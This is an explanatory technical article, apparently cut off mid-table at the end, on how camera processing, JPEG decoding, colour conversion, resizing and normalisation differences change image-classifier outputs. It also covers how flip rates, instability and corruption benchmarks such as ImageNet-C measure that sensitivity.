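# Robustness of deployed neural networks to ordinary preprocessing differences

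## What happens to an image before a neural network sees it?

An image-recognition network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by running the network on labelled pictures and correcting its mistakes. Its input is a fixed-size grid of numbers, so other software must first decode the image file, put the colour channels in the expected order, resize the picture and rescale the values. Preprocessing is everything that happens between the stored file, or the camera's signal, and the numbers that enter the network. Two programs can both preprocess an image correctly and still produce slightly different numbers, and the same network may then give different answers for what a person would call the same image.

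To illustrate the steps, we can follow a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph of a dog from a phone camera to a classifier, a network that assigns each image to one category from a fixed list.

### From the sensor to the file

The camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, each behind a red, green or blue filter, so each cell records only one colour. The raw reading goes to the image signal processor, a chip or program that turns it into a viewable picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how phone cameras work, describes the usual sequence. The processor subtracts the faint signal that the cells produce even in darkness, fills in defective cells from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light arrives. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the cells around it, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour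 values in a finished photo are estimates. White balance removes the tint of the lighting. Colour and tone adjustments then reduce the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels to 256 or 1,024. Noise reduction smooths away grain, and a last conversion puts the colours into the standard range for screens.

Almost all of these steps have settings, many of which are a matter of taste. Stronger smoothing, for example, removes more grain but also more fine detail. Two manufacturers can buy the same processor and tune it to different looks, and some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. None of these versions is the correct one, but the differences matter to neural networks because most vision networks learn from finished pictures rather than raw readings. *FreqAdapt* (Li and Li, 2026) attributes this practice largely to the public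 image collections ImageNet and COCO, which contain 8-bit pictures that cameras had already processed for human viewers.

The phone then compresses the result, usually as a JPEG. This format separates brightness from colour, commonly stores the colour at lower resolution (chroma subsampling), and rounds off fine detail whose loss the eye is unlikely to notice. A quality setting, normally a number up to 100, controls how much detail is lost. App developers have good reason to choose different settings, because the setting strongly affects file size. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) compressed the same phone photos at several settings and got files that averaged 3.05 megabytes at quality 100, 0.65 at quality 85 and 0.25 at quality 50.

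### From the file to the numbers

Decoding turns the compressed file into a grid of red, green and blue values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require bit-identical output. Two decoders can therefore return slightly different pixels from the same file.

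The next step is to arrange the colours. Most neural network software takes them in the order red, green, blue, but OpenCV, a widely used image library, returns blue, green, red by default. Some hardware decoders instead output brightness and two colour-difference channels, which another program must convert to red, green and blue, with some loss to rounding. If the photographer held the phone sideways, a program also has to turn the picture upright.

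The dog photo is still far too large. PyTorch, a popular library for building networks, documents the exact preprocessing for one set of weights of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The image is resized to 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, and then the central 224 by 224 pixels are cut out. The 256 applies to the shorter side, so the photo shrinks to about 341 by 256, and each remaining pixel replaces about 137 original ones. The resizer's interpolation kernel, the weighting function that combines input pixels into one output pixel, determines how much each of those 137 contributes and whether some contribute at all. The crop then discards about a third of the width and an eighth of the height, so about 57% of the photo's area reaches the network.

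Other recipes keep a different part of the scene. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) lists three in common use: cut a square from the middle and shrink it, shrink the picture until its short side fits and then crop, or shrink it to a size larger than the final one and then crop. Some programs instead squash the whole frame into a square or pad it with black bars. One recipe may cut off the head of a dog at the edge of the frame, while another keeps it.

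What remains is to turn whole numbers into decimals and normalise them, which means shifting and scaling them into the range the weights fit. For a pixel value *x* the PyTorch recipe computes

(*x* / 255 − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and the spread of that colour, 0.485 and 0.229 for red. A red value of 128 becomes 0.074, and a value of 131 becomes 0.125. Other networks need values from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1. Even the order of operations is a choice with consequences: Li and colleagues found that normalising before the conversion to decimals gives a different result from normalising after it, because arithmetic on whole numbers drops the fractions. At the end of all this the dog is a block of 150,528 numbers.

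### Scores, first choice and margin

ResNet-50 uses those numbers to compute 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The app then reports the category with the highest score and usually discards the rest.

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest. Suppose the network gives 0.46 to "husky" and 0.44 to "malamute", a margin of 0.02. If a change in preprocessing lowers the husky score by 0.015 and raises the malamute score by the same amount, the app prints a different breed. A user who sees only the printed label cannot tell how small the margin was. A change that shifts every score by at most *d* cannot alter the first choice as long as the margin is larger than 2*d*. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same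 reasoning to medical images, where a numerical difference does no harm while the margin is large and becomes visible once it changes the leading answer.

### One pipeline in training, another in use

During training, developers usually pass every picture through one pipeline, often their software's default, and the network's weights come to fit the numbers that pipeline produces. The trained network then moves to other machines. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, gives a typical example in which developers train with NVIDIA's image-loading library on NVIDIA's processors and deploy with Huawei's decoding library on Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies build these libraries to run fast on their own hardware and don't design them to match each other.

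On a phone, the mismatch tends to come from hand-written code. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), which draws on conversations with engineers who ship such products, describes app developers who have to imitate the training pipeline in new code with no easy way to check the result. In other systems, the phone only takes the picture and a server processes it. The server in *Measurement-driven Analysis of an Edge-Assisted Object Recognition System* (2020) decompresses each image, resamples or pads it, rotates it and converts its pixel values to decimals, using code designed to reduce memory traffic. Specialised chips have their own conventions. For example, the ResNet-50 that FuriosaAI documents for its chips on its *resnet50 v1.5* page takes colours in the order blue, green, red.

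Documentation only partly solves the problem. According to PyTorch's guide to pretrained networks, users must preprocess their images, but there is no standard way to do it. For some of the networks in the 2020 mobile benchmark, the exact training details were unavailable. Some teams avoid the problem by shipping the preprocessing code with the network, which works only if the same code can run in both testing and deployment. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) uses one shared function to prepare every image in both settings.

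Apart from preprocessing, chips can also differ in how they carry out the network's own arithmetic, but these differences look small at full (32-bit) precision. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same classifier on several kinds of processor. At 32-bit precision, every pair compared gave the same first choice on all 1,000 test images. After Shin compressed the network to 8-bit numbers, agreement fell to about 96% between some pairs.

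### Which differences are benign?

A benign difference is a change in the input that comes from ordinary software, hardware or handling, that nobody chose in order to cause an error, and that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Intent separates it from an adversarial perturbation, which someone searches for because it makes the network err. "Benign" describes only where the change comes from, and a benign difference can easily change the network's answer from right to wrong.

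The clearest example of an ordinary preprocessing difference is a change of decoder, the program that turns an image file into pixels. Both decoders follow the standard, and a picture of a dog still shows a dog. The same is true of two versions of a resizer. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, a November 2026 study of vision-language models (models that take images and text together and answer in text), found that a direct call to a standard resizing method differed from the model's own resizing step by up to three grey levels out of 255. The difference between JPEG quality 85 and 95 is also ordinary, since ordinary apps use both and few people could tell the results apart.

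Quality 10 is harder to classify. Somebody may well have saved the file that way without bad intent, and the animal is probably still recognisable, so a literal reading of the definition would include it. But the picture shows blocks and smeared colours, and it may no longer have enough detail to answer a finer question, such as the breed. It is better classed as a corruption, meaning a degradation such as noise, blur or heavy compression, which researchers usually apply at graded strengths. There is no sharp line between 85 and 10, so researchers who compare compression settings have to state which ones they used.

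Changing an image's height or width by one pixel is benign, but it can greatly change what a vision-language model receives. These models often divide an image into tiles according to its size, so one extra pixel can push the image past a size threshold and change the number of tiles. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) tests the effect of one-pixel size changes on these models.

Swapping the red and blue channels is a preprocessing error, meaning a step that departs from what the network requires. A network trained on red-green-blue input needs the colours in that order, so a program that supplies them in the other order has a bug. The swap isn't malicious, and a bluish dog is still a dog, but a difference is "ordinary" only if the software works as intended. Telling the two apart depends on knowing what the network requires, and published work disagrees about resizing. Qiu and colleagues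 count a resizer that differs from the training one among their "preprocessing bugs", while *SysNoise* treats this as unavoidable variation between systems. Both positions are defensible, because a substitute resizer is an error if the developers published the exact method but a legitimate reading of the instructions if they published only "224 by 224".

The effect of stretching an image depends on the task. Classifiers commonly squash an ordinary photo into a square instead of resizing and cropping it, and Shin found that this changed top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the first choice is correct, by 1.07 percentage points. Squashing can do far more harm in a measuring task. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, applied a network trained on wide hospital scans to tall images from a handheld ultrasound probe.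 Squashing the images to fit gave an average error of 49.45 millimetres on heads about 312 millimetres around, roughly three times the 16.12 millimetres from a pipeline that kept the proportions, though the study covers only 18 patients. The researchers undid the stretch before measuring, so the larger error came from the network tracing squashed heads badly, not from measuring a distorted image. If they had measured on the stretched image, the correct answer would have changed too, and the stretch would not have met the definition of an ordinary preprocessing difference.

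Errors generally affect accuracy more than legitimate differences do. When Qiu and colleagues introduced one fault at a time into a phone app running several well-known classifiers, a different resizer changed top-1 accuracy by 1–3%. Swapped colours lowered it by 7–19%, a wrong number range by up to 20%, and a picture turned on its side by 21–39%.

### Why nobody notices

None of those faults made the app crash. The program stops with an error message if the grid has the wrong dimensions, but if only the contents are wrong, it runs normally and produces a label. Li and colleagues call the results "silent errors", and Qiu and colleagues report that engineers can take weeks or months to trace one. Looking at the photo does not help, because the file itself is fine. Even a wrong number range is only equivalent to washing out the picture, which the network still recognises fairly often.

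Average accuracy can also hide the problem. Cidon and colleagues had five phones photograph the same pictures on a computer screen under controlled light, then ran one network on all the photos. Accuracy was similar across phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the average because errors on one phone's photos are offset by errors on another phone's photos of different pictures.

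## How is sensitivity to preprocessing measured?

The five phones in the study by Cidon and colleagues had similar accuracy but gave different answers for one picture in six or seven, so the choice of measure can determine whether a study finds a problem. The basic experiment is a paired comparison, in which a researcher runs one set of labelled images through two preprocessing pipelines and feeds both results to the same trained network. Pipeline A is the reference, usually the preprocessing used in training. Pipeline B differs from it in a single step, such as the resizing method. Because the weights and images stay the same, that step accounts for every change in the answers, provided the network always gives the same answer for the same input.

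### Counting the changes

An answer can change in three ways. In a harmful flip, the network is right under A and wrong under B. In a helpful flip, it is wrong under A and right under B. In a wrong-to-wrong flip, it swaps one incorrect class for another. If *h*, *g* and *w* are the shares of all test images in these groups, then

accuracy drop = accuracy under A − accuracy under B = *h* − *g*

instability = *h* + *g*

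flip rate = *h* + *g* + *w*

With two pipelines, instability is the share of images that the network gets right under one and wrong under the other. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* uses the same quantity under the name "correctness-flip rate".

Suppose a classifier gives these results on 10,000 images:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 7,360 | 240 |
| Wrong under A | 200 | 2,200 |

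For 160 of the 2,200 images in the last cell, the network chose a different wrong class under B. Accuracy drops 0.4 points, from 76.0% under A to 75.6% under B. The flip rate is (240 + 200 + 160) / 10,000, or 6.0%, and the instability is 4.4%. A team that looked only at accuracy would probably approve pipeline B, although about one answer in seventeen would change.

The two accuracies alone give very little information about the flips. With accuracies of 76.0% and 75.6%, the instability could be as low as 0.4%, if 40 images went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, or as high as 48.4%, if B corrected all of A's mistakes and made 2,440 new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the results image by image.

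Is the drop of 0.4 points real, or could it be luck in the choice of test images? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 440 images whose correctness changed. If the two pipelines were equally accurate in general, each of these images would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 440 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(harmful − helpful)² / (harmful + helpful) = (240 − 200)² / 440 = 1,600 / 440 = 3.64

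Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly −0.01 to 0.81 points. Testing A and B on two separate sets of 10,000 images would have made the interval almost three times as wide, because differences between the sets would have added to the uncertainty.

A non-significant result from McNemar's test cannot establish that two pipelines are interchangeable. The test compares the number of harmful flips with the number of helpful ones, so the statistic would be exactly zero if there were 2,000 of each. The result also depends on the size of the test set. The same proportions on 40,000 images would give a statistic of 14.5, which is highly significant, though the drop would still be 0.4 points.

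### More than two variants

A photo app may have to handle dozens of phone models and several versions of the same library. Across all these conditions, instability is the share of images that the network gets right under at least one condition and wrong under at least one other. Cidon and colleagues left out images that the network got wrong under every condition because it is hard to say that one wrong class is more wrong than another.

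The any-of-*k* flip rate is the share of images whose answer differs from the reference answer under at least one of *k* variants. It grows quickly with *k*. If every image had a 1% chance of flipping on each draw, and the draws were independent, the rate over 15 draws would be

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 1 − 0.86 = 0.14

or about 14%.

Real draws on one image are not independent, because they all start from the same margin. If 1% of images flip on every draw and the rest never do, the average chance of a flip per draw is 1%, and so is the any-of-15 rate, the share of images that flip at least once in 15 draws. If 10% of images each have a 10% chance of flipping on each draw, the average is still 1%, but the any-of-15 rate is 7.9%.

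The same ambiguity affects published figures. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* that 15 slight exposure changes per image altered GPT-5.5's answer at least once for 9.6% of images. The average flip rate per exposure change could therefore be anywhere from 0.64% to 9.6%.

Any-of-*k* rates are comparable only at the same *k*. A study with 15 variants will tend to report more flips than a study with five, even if the networks are equally sensitive. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) formally require that, under their own measures, a larger set of variants never makes a network look more robust.

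Another option is to measure the largest accuracy drop over all variants. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports this for 133 image changes because an average can hide rare but severe failures. However, the maximum of many noisy results is biased upwards. One of the paper's two datasets has 869 test images. With that many images and an instability of 5%, each measured drop would have a standard error of about 0.76 points, and the largest of 133 independent results would be near two points even if none of the changes truly reduced accuracy. This bias is far too small to explain the paper's worst results, but it would matter in a study of small preprocessing differences.

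| Measure | Value in the example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 0.4 points | Harmful and helpful flips that cancel out |
| Instability | 4.4% | Changes between wrong answers; which pipeline was right |
| Flip rate | 6.0% | Whether answers got better or worse |
| Any-of-*k* flip rate | Needs more variants | How many of the *k* variants changed the answer |
| Worst-case drop | Needs more variants | How the network does under all the other variants |

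### What counts as a different answer?

All of these measures depend on how finely the study divides answers into classes. A flip from "husky" to "malamute" counts as much as a flip from "husky" to "lorry", but a test that merged all dogs into one class would not count the first flip. Cidon and colleagues checked their labels by hand and accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine, since the two ImageNet categories overlap.

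Free-text answers need a further rule because their text can change without affecting whether they are correct. For questions about charts, *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* accepts numbers within 5% of the correct value, so if the true value is 100, answers of 100 and 104 for two versions of an image are both correct. Jung and colleagues convert each reply to one of the permitted options before comparing replies, and they exclude images for which this fails on the original version.

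Unlike accuracy, flip rates can be measured without correct labels, so a company can measure them on its users' photos. But a flip rate counts only the images whose answer changes. If a new decoder cuts an image's margin from 0.30 to 0.01, the image counts as unchanged, although another small difference could then change the answer.

Liu and colleagues measure the shift before any answer comes out. They look at the embedding, the list of numbers with which a network summarises an image and from which a classifier can then choose a category. One of their scores takes the two least similar embeddings among all versions of an image:

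(1 − smallest cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for two that point in opposite directions, but the score based on it runs from 0 to 1. Another score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy on altered images was roughly a linear function of these scores, so a team could estimate the loss of accuracy on a new set of images without labelling them. This relationship holds only for averages, and whether a shift changes the answer for a single image depends on that image's margin.

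The choice of test settings also matters. For JPEG compression of images given to one version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, five evenly spaced quality levels captured nearly the full spread, but it took at least 20 randomly chosen levels to do the same.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

The best-known benchmarks in this area cover much more than preprocessing. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, published two altered versions of the ImageNet validation pictures. ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity:

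- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions vary between images. Each foggy image, for example, has a different pattern of fog. The rules discourage training on these corruptions, but the benchmark includes four others for tuning methods.

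Fog makes objects harder to recognise than a change in brightness does, so a plain average would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For each corruption,

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates over five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 corruptions and expresses it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. In the first results, ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, scored 62.2.

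Much of the apparent progress came from better accuracy on clean images. A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's clean error, so it compares only the losses that the corruption causes. ResNet-50 scored 105.0, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. ResNeXt-101 did better, at 80.1.

The main weakness of mean corruption error (mCE) for studying preprocessing is that it combines results from all five severity levels. Benign preprocessing differences are at most about as severe as the mildest level, where two networks with the same mCE may behave quite differently.

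ImageNet-P comes closer to the subject. It turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes, using ten types of perturbation. In one type the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly changes scale, tilts or brightens. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the first choice changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames,

flip probability = number of adjacent frame pairs with different first choices / *m*(*n* − 1)

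For the two noise types, whose frames have no natural order, each noisy frame is compared with the clean original instead of the previous frame. In the scale sequences, ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of the steps, even though consecutive frames differ only slightly.

Comparing only neighbouring frames can understate a lasting change. If a network changes its answer once, halfway through a 31-frame sequence, and keeps the new answer, the flip probability is only 3.3%, although its answer differs from the original on about half the frames. The term "flip rate" can also mislead, because Hendrycks and Dietterich use it for a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0% therefore means that it flipped a little over half as often as AlexNet, not that 58% of its answers changed.

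The two benchmarks can give conflicting results. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, made the VGG-19 classifier more robust to corruptions but less robust to the small perturbations in ImageNet-P. A good corruption score is therefore weak evidence that a network will still work well with a different resizer.

### Current scores and newer benchmarks

The 2019 scores are out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a large vision network from Meta and reports that the network's ImageNet-C error score is 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2, and 30.0 for Google's SigLIP 2 (lower is better). The comparison itself involves a preprocessing choice, because the test images were 448 or 512 pixels wide, depending on the size of the patches each network divides its input into.

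*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C when it classifies images without any training on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 55.0% for brightness changes, 33.5% for JPEG compression and 13.0% for Gaussian noise. The setup differs too much from the DINOv3 test for a direct comparison, but some networks in use still do poorly on ImageNet-C.

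Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *LAION-C*, that a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with the distortions. ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on damage they had never seen, but networks now learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions at five intensities, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It contains more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes.

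The new distortions in LAION-C separated the networks much more clearly than other common robustness tests did. Across nine networks trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on the other tests. Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best human observers on most distortions. To check that the distorted images still held enough information to be classified, they trained one network directly on the distortions. Its accuracy on the sticker images rose from 24.6% to 67.4%.

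However, this makes the test less relevant to preprocessing, because image decoders don't cover photos with stickers. The relevant differences are the ordinary ones that web images already contain, and a network trained on those images has a real advantage in use.

Other successors stay closer to the original design. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests on ImageNet-C and also on ImageNet-C-bar, which has 10 new corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 that account for the scene's three-dimensional shape. Small networks still do poorly on the two added sets. In *Later Is Better* (2026), the small classifier DeiT-S, running with a shortcut that saves computation, averaged about 50% on ImageNet-C-bar and about 42% on ImageNet-3DCC at the highest severity.

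Two benchmarks from 2025 adapt the approach to models that handle both images and text. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) chooses corruptions for particular fields of use and reports both accuracy and the probability that a label changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies 19 corruptions, but selects test questions partly because their answers changed under corruption. This selection makes the test efficient for comparing models, but its flip rates will overstate how often answers change on ordinary images.

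Scores with similar names may also have different formulas. The "relative corruption error" of Saxena and colleagues divides the accuracy drop by the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image at all, whereas the 2019 relative score divides it by AlexNet's drop. The two scores therefore cannot be compared directly.

None of these benchmarks replaces one working decoder or resizer with another. A researcher who wants to test such replacements has to build the variants from real software, as the SysNoise benchmark does.

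### Controls

Before attributing a flip to preprocessing, a researcher needs to know how often the answer changes when the preprocessing stays the same. An ordinary classifier on one machine usually returns the same label for the same image. A vision-language model may generate its words partly at random, and a model on a company's server may vary for reasons that outsiders cannot see. Researchers can measure this variation by running pipeline A twice and calculating the flip rate between the two runs. If two runs of A give different answers on 2% of images, and A and B give different answers on 6%, preprocessing accounts for roughly four of the six percentage points.

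The number of repeated runs must also match the number of runs in the main experiment. A model that randomly changes its answer on 0.5% of runs, independently each time, would have an any-of-15 flip rate of about 7% even if the image never changed.

Jung and colleagues removed this randomness for the models they could run themselves by making each model always output its most probable next word, processing one input at a time and fixing the other sources of variation. When they repeated one complete test, all 1,040 answers were the same. These settings may be unavailable for models behind a company's interface, so the repeated run matters more there. In camera experiments, the equivalent control is a second photo from the same phone. Cidon and colleagues found some instability between such repeats, though much less than between different phones.

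A fixed reference pipeline is just as important. A one-point drop from the original training pipeline is a different result from a one-point drop from some library's default, and swapping the two pipelines being compared turns every harmful flip into a helpful one. The researcher also has to make sure that nothing else changes, including when the test images are saved. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the images in the noise tests are slightly compressed. Jung and colleagues saved their altered images as lossless PNG files.

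Sometimes the preprocessing step under study cannot be changed alone. For example, a one-pixel resize that changes a vision-language model's tiling also changes the pixels. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* therefore pairs each resize that changes the tiling with a nearby one-pixel resize of the same image that does not. The difference between the two correctness-flip rates estimates the extra instability where the tiling changes. To separate the two effects, the study then changes the tiling while holding the image fixed, and changes the image while holding the tiling fixed.

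Confidence intervals have to respect the fact that variants of one photo resemble each other. Fifteen variants of 1,000 photos give 15,000 answers, but nothing like 15,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between results on the same photo is *r*, the effective number is

15,000 / (1 + 14*r*)

With *r* = 0.5 this is 1,875, and an interval that ignored the clustering would be almost three times too narrow. A common solution, which *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* uses, is to repeatedly draw source images at random, keep all the results for each image together, and measure how much the estimate varies.

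A study should report the effect of each step alone and of all the steps together, because the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. Suppose a model scores "husky" 0.020 above "malamute", and a new decoder and a new resizer each reduce that lead by 0.012. Neither changes the answer alone, but together they do. Two changes can also offset each other, so that the second restores an answer the first had flipped. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps, and five steps with two options each already give 32 pipelines. Changing each step alone and then all five at once takes only seven runs, including the reference, and is enough to show whether the separate effects roughly predict the combined effect.

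## Why do two programs decode the same JPEG file differently?

Decoding is the first step where two pipelines that start from the same file can diverge. A JPEG file stores rounded numbers that describe patterns of brightness and colour in small blocks, and the decoder calculates the pixels from them. A PNG file has only one correct decoding, but Tao (2024) explains in *JPEG Chroma Upsampling* that a JPEG file has several, because the standard leaves some of the arithmetic to the programmer.

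Developers often change decoders to save time. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) reports that three Python decoders ran about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, on 1,668 camera originals and copies that had passed through social media. The eight image-loading pipelines timed in *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026) used five different decoders.

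### From stored numbers to blocks of brightness

When a camera or app writes a JPEG, it converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour-difference channels, Cb and Cr. It splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and expresses each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, each weighted by a coefficient. It then divides each coefficient by an entry in a table, rounds the result to a whole number and compresses the whole numbers.

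The decoder works backwards, starting with entropy decoding, which unpacks the bits back into whole-number coefficients. This step loses nothing and has one correct result. *Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022) compared the versions of libjpeg, the free library inside many image programs, from 1998 to 2022 and found that all of them read the same coefficients from a file. Damaged files are an exception. For example, *tf.io.decode_jpeg* in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, rejects a truncated file by default but has a setting that recovers what it can.

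The decoder then multiplies each whole number by its table entry, a step called dequantisation. If the file contains −4 and the entry is 16, the coefficient is −64. The encoder's rounding discarded the original value, which might have been −61 or −70, but every decoder computes the same −64.

Decoders start to disagree at the inverse discrete cosine transform, which adds the 64 patterns together. For the pixel in row *m* and column *n* of a block, both counted from 0 to 7, the value is

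f(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk / 16] cos[(2n + 1)πl / 16]

where *k* and *l* also run from 0 to 7, F(k, l) is a coefficient, α(0) is √(1/8) and every other α is 1/2. The decoder then adds 128. If F(0, 0) is −64 and all other coefficients are zero, each pixel gets −64/8 = −8, and the block is a flat area with a brightness of 120. If F(0, 0) is −60, the exact answer is 120.5, and a program can reasonably return either 120 or 121.

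Most of the cosines have endless decimals, so every program approximates them. libjpeg-turbo, a faster offshoot of libjpeg, offers three methods. The default is an accurate method that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the alternatives are a fast whole-number method and a floating-point method. The fast method dates from 1991, when an ordinary PC needed minutes to decode a one-megapixel picture. On recent processors it shortens decoding by at most about 15%, and on many it saves almost no time.

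For files saved at quality 85 or below, the developers of libjpeg-turbo expect little or no visible difference between the fast and the accurate method. At quality 97 the fast method typically costs 4 to 6 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two images match:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

A higher PSNR means a closer match, and a loss of 4 to 6 decibels makes the typical error 1.6 to 2 times as large. The fast method therefore does the most damage to the best-preserved photos. The drawback of the floating-point method is that its rounding may vary from one machine to another.

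### Filling in the missing colour

Most JPEGs use a form of chroma subsampling called 4:2:0, which stores one value in each colour channel (Cb and Cr) for every 2 by 2 block of pixels. In Tao's example, an 800 by 600 picture has a brightness value for every pixel but only 400 by 300 values in each colour channel, so the decoder has to produce the other three quarters of the colour values.

The simplest method copies each colour value to all four pixels. The more careful method, which libjpeg calls "fancy upsampling", blends neighbouring values. In one dimension each new value is three quarters of the nearer stored value plus one quarter of the next nearest. In two dimensions the weights are 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Suppose a grey area with Cr = 128 meets a reddish one with Cr = 180. The two pixels on either side of the boundary then get these values:

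| | Grey side | Reddish side |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 128 | 180 |
| Blending | 141 | 167 |

Colour conversion turns the 13-level gap in Cr into a gap of about 18 levels in the red channel. The two methods give identical results away from the boundary, where neighbouring colour values are equal.

Blending also requires a rule for rounding fractions. Always rounding halves up would make the colour values slightly too large on average, so Lane's *jdsample.c*, part of libjpeg in the 1990s, rounds them up at one pixel and down at the next. Copying takes less computation because several pixels share the same colour values. Lane's *jdmerge.c* calculates the colour part of the conversion once and reuses it for those pixels.

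Since version 7, released in 2009, libjpeg has used a third method. It places the 64 coefficients of a colour block in the corner of a 16 by 16 table, fills the other 192 places with zeros and runs a larger inverse transform, which yields 256 colour values directly. In *A Study on the Usefulness of DCT Scaling and SmartScale*, a report for the libjpeg-turbo project, Commander finds that enlarging a picture this way tends to keep edges sharp but leaves faint ripples beside them.

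All three methods are legitimate. Tao compared copying and blending on three pictures and found the difference hard to see on a modern screen, but at 16 times magnification, the copied colours formed visible 2 by 2 blocks.

### From brightness and colour to red, green and blue

The last calculation turns Y, Cb and Cr into red, green and blue. Ordinary JPEG files follow a convention called JFIF, which takes its formulas from BT.601, a standard for digital television, and lets all three channels use the full range from 0 to 255:

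R = Y + 1.402 (Cr − 128)
G = Y − 0.344136 (Cb − 128) − 0.714136 (Cr − 128)
B = Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128)

For Y = 120, Cb = 100 and Cr = 180, this gives red, green and blue values of 192.90, 92.50 and 70.38, which round to (193, 93, 70), a reddish brown.

The exact green value is 92.5007, which is barely enough to round up to 93. To save time, some programs replace the decimals in the conversion with fractions of 256, as in the integer version given in *SysNoise*. Using 88/256 and 183/256 for the two decimals gives a green value of 92.45, which rounds to 92. Programs also clip results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255, so a calculated red of 303 becomes 255. Rounding and clipping both discard information, so converting an image to Y, Cb and Cr and back does not always restore the original pixels.

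A one-level difference from rounding is benign. Using the wrong formulas changes the colour much more. High-definition video generally uses a newer standard, BT.709, with different coefficients. Video also commonly limits brightness to the range from 16 for black to 235 for white, known as video range, so its conversion has to stretch the values. The same three stored numbers then give these colours:

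| How the program interprets (120, 100, 180) | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|
| BT.601, full range | 193, 93, 70 |
| BT.709, full range | 202, 101, 68 |
| BT.601, video range | 204, 90, 65 |
| BT.601, full range, with red and blue swapped | 70, 93, 193 |

Only the first row is correct for an ordinary JPEG. A frame of high-definition video usually needs BT.709 with video range, so a program that handles both photos and video has to track where each image came from.

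### How far apart are real decoders?

Beneš and colleagues tested 14 versions of JPEG software, comprising libjpeg 6b to 9e and one release of libjpeg-turbo. They compressed 1,000 colour images, each 256 by 256 pixels, at quality 75 with 4:2:0 subsampling, then decoded every file with every version. Under default settings, the versions fell into three groups with identical output within each group: 6b with libjpeg-turbo, 7 to 9, and 9a to 9e.

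The next table compares those groups and shows the effect of changing one setting within version 9e. The last column gives the PSNR as a typical (root-mean-square) difference per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change | Images that changed, of 1,000 | Median PSNR (dB) | Typical difference (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
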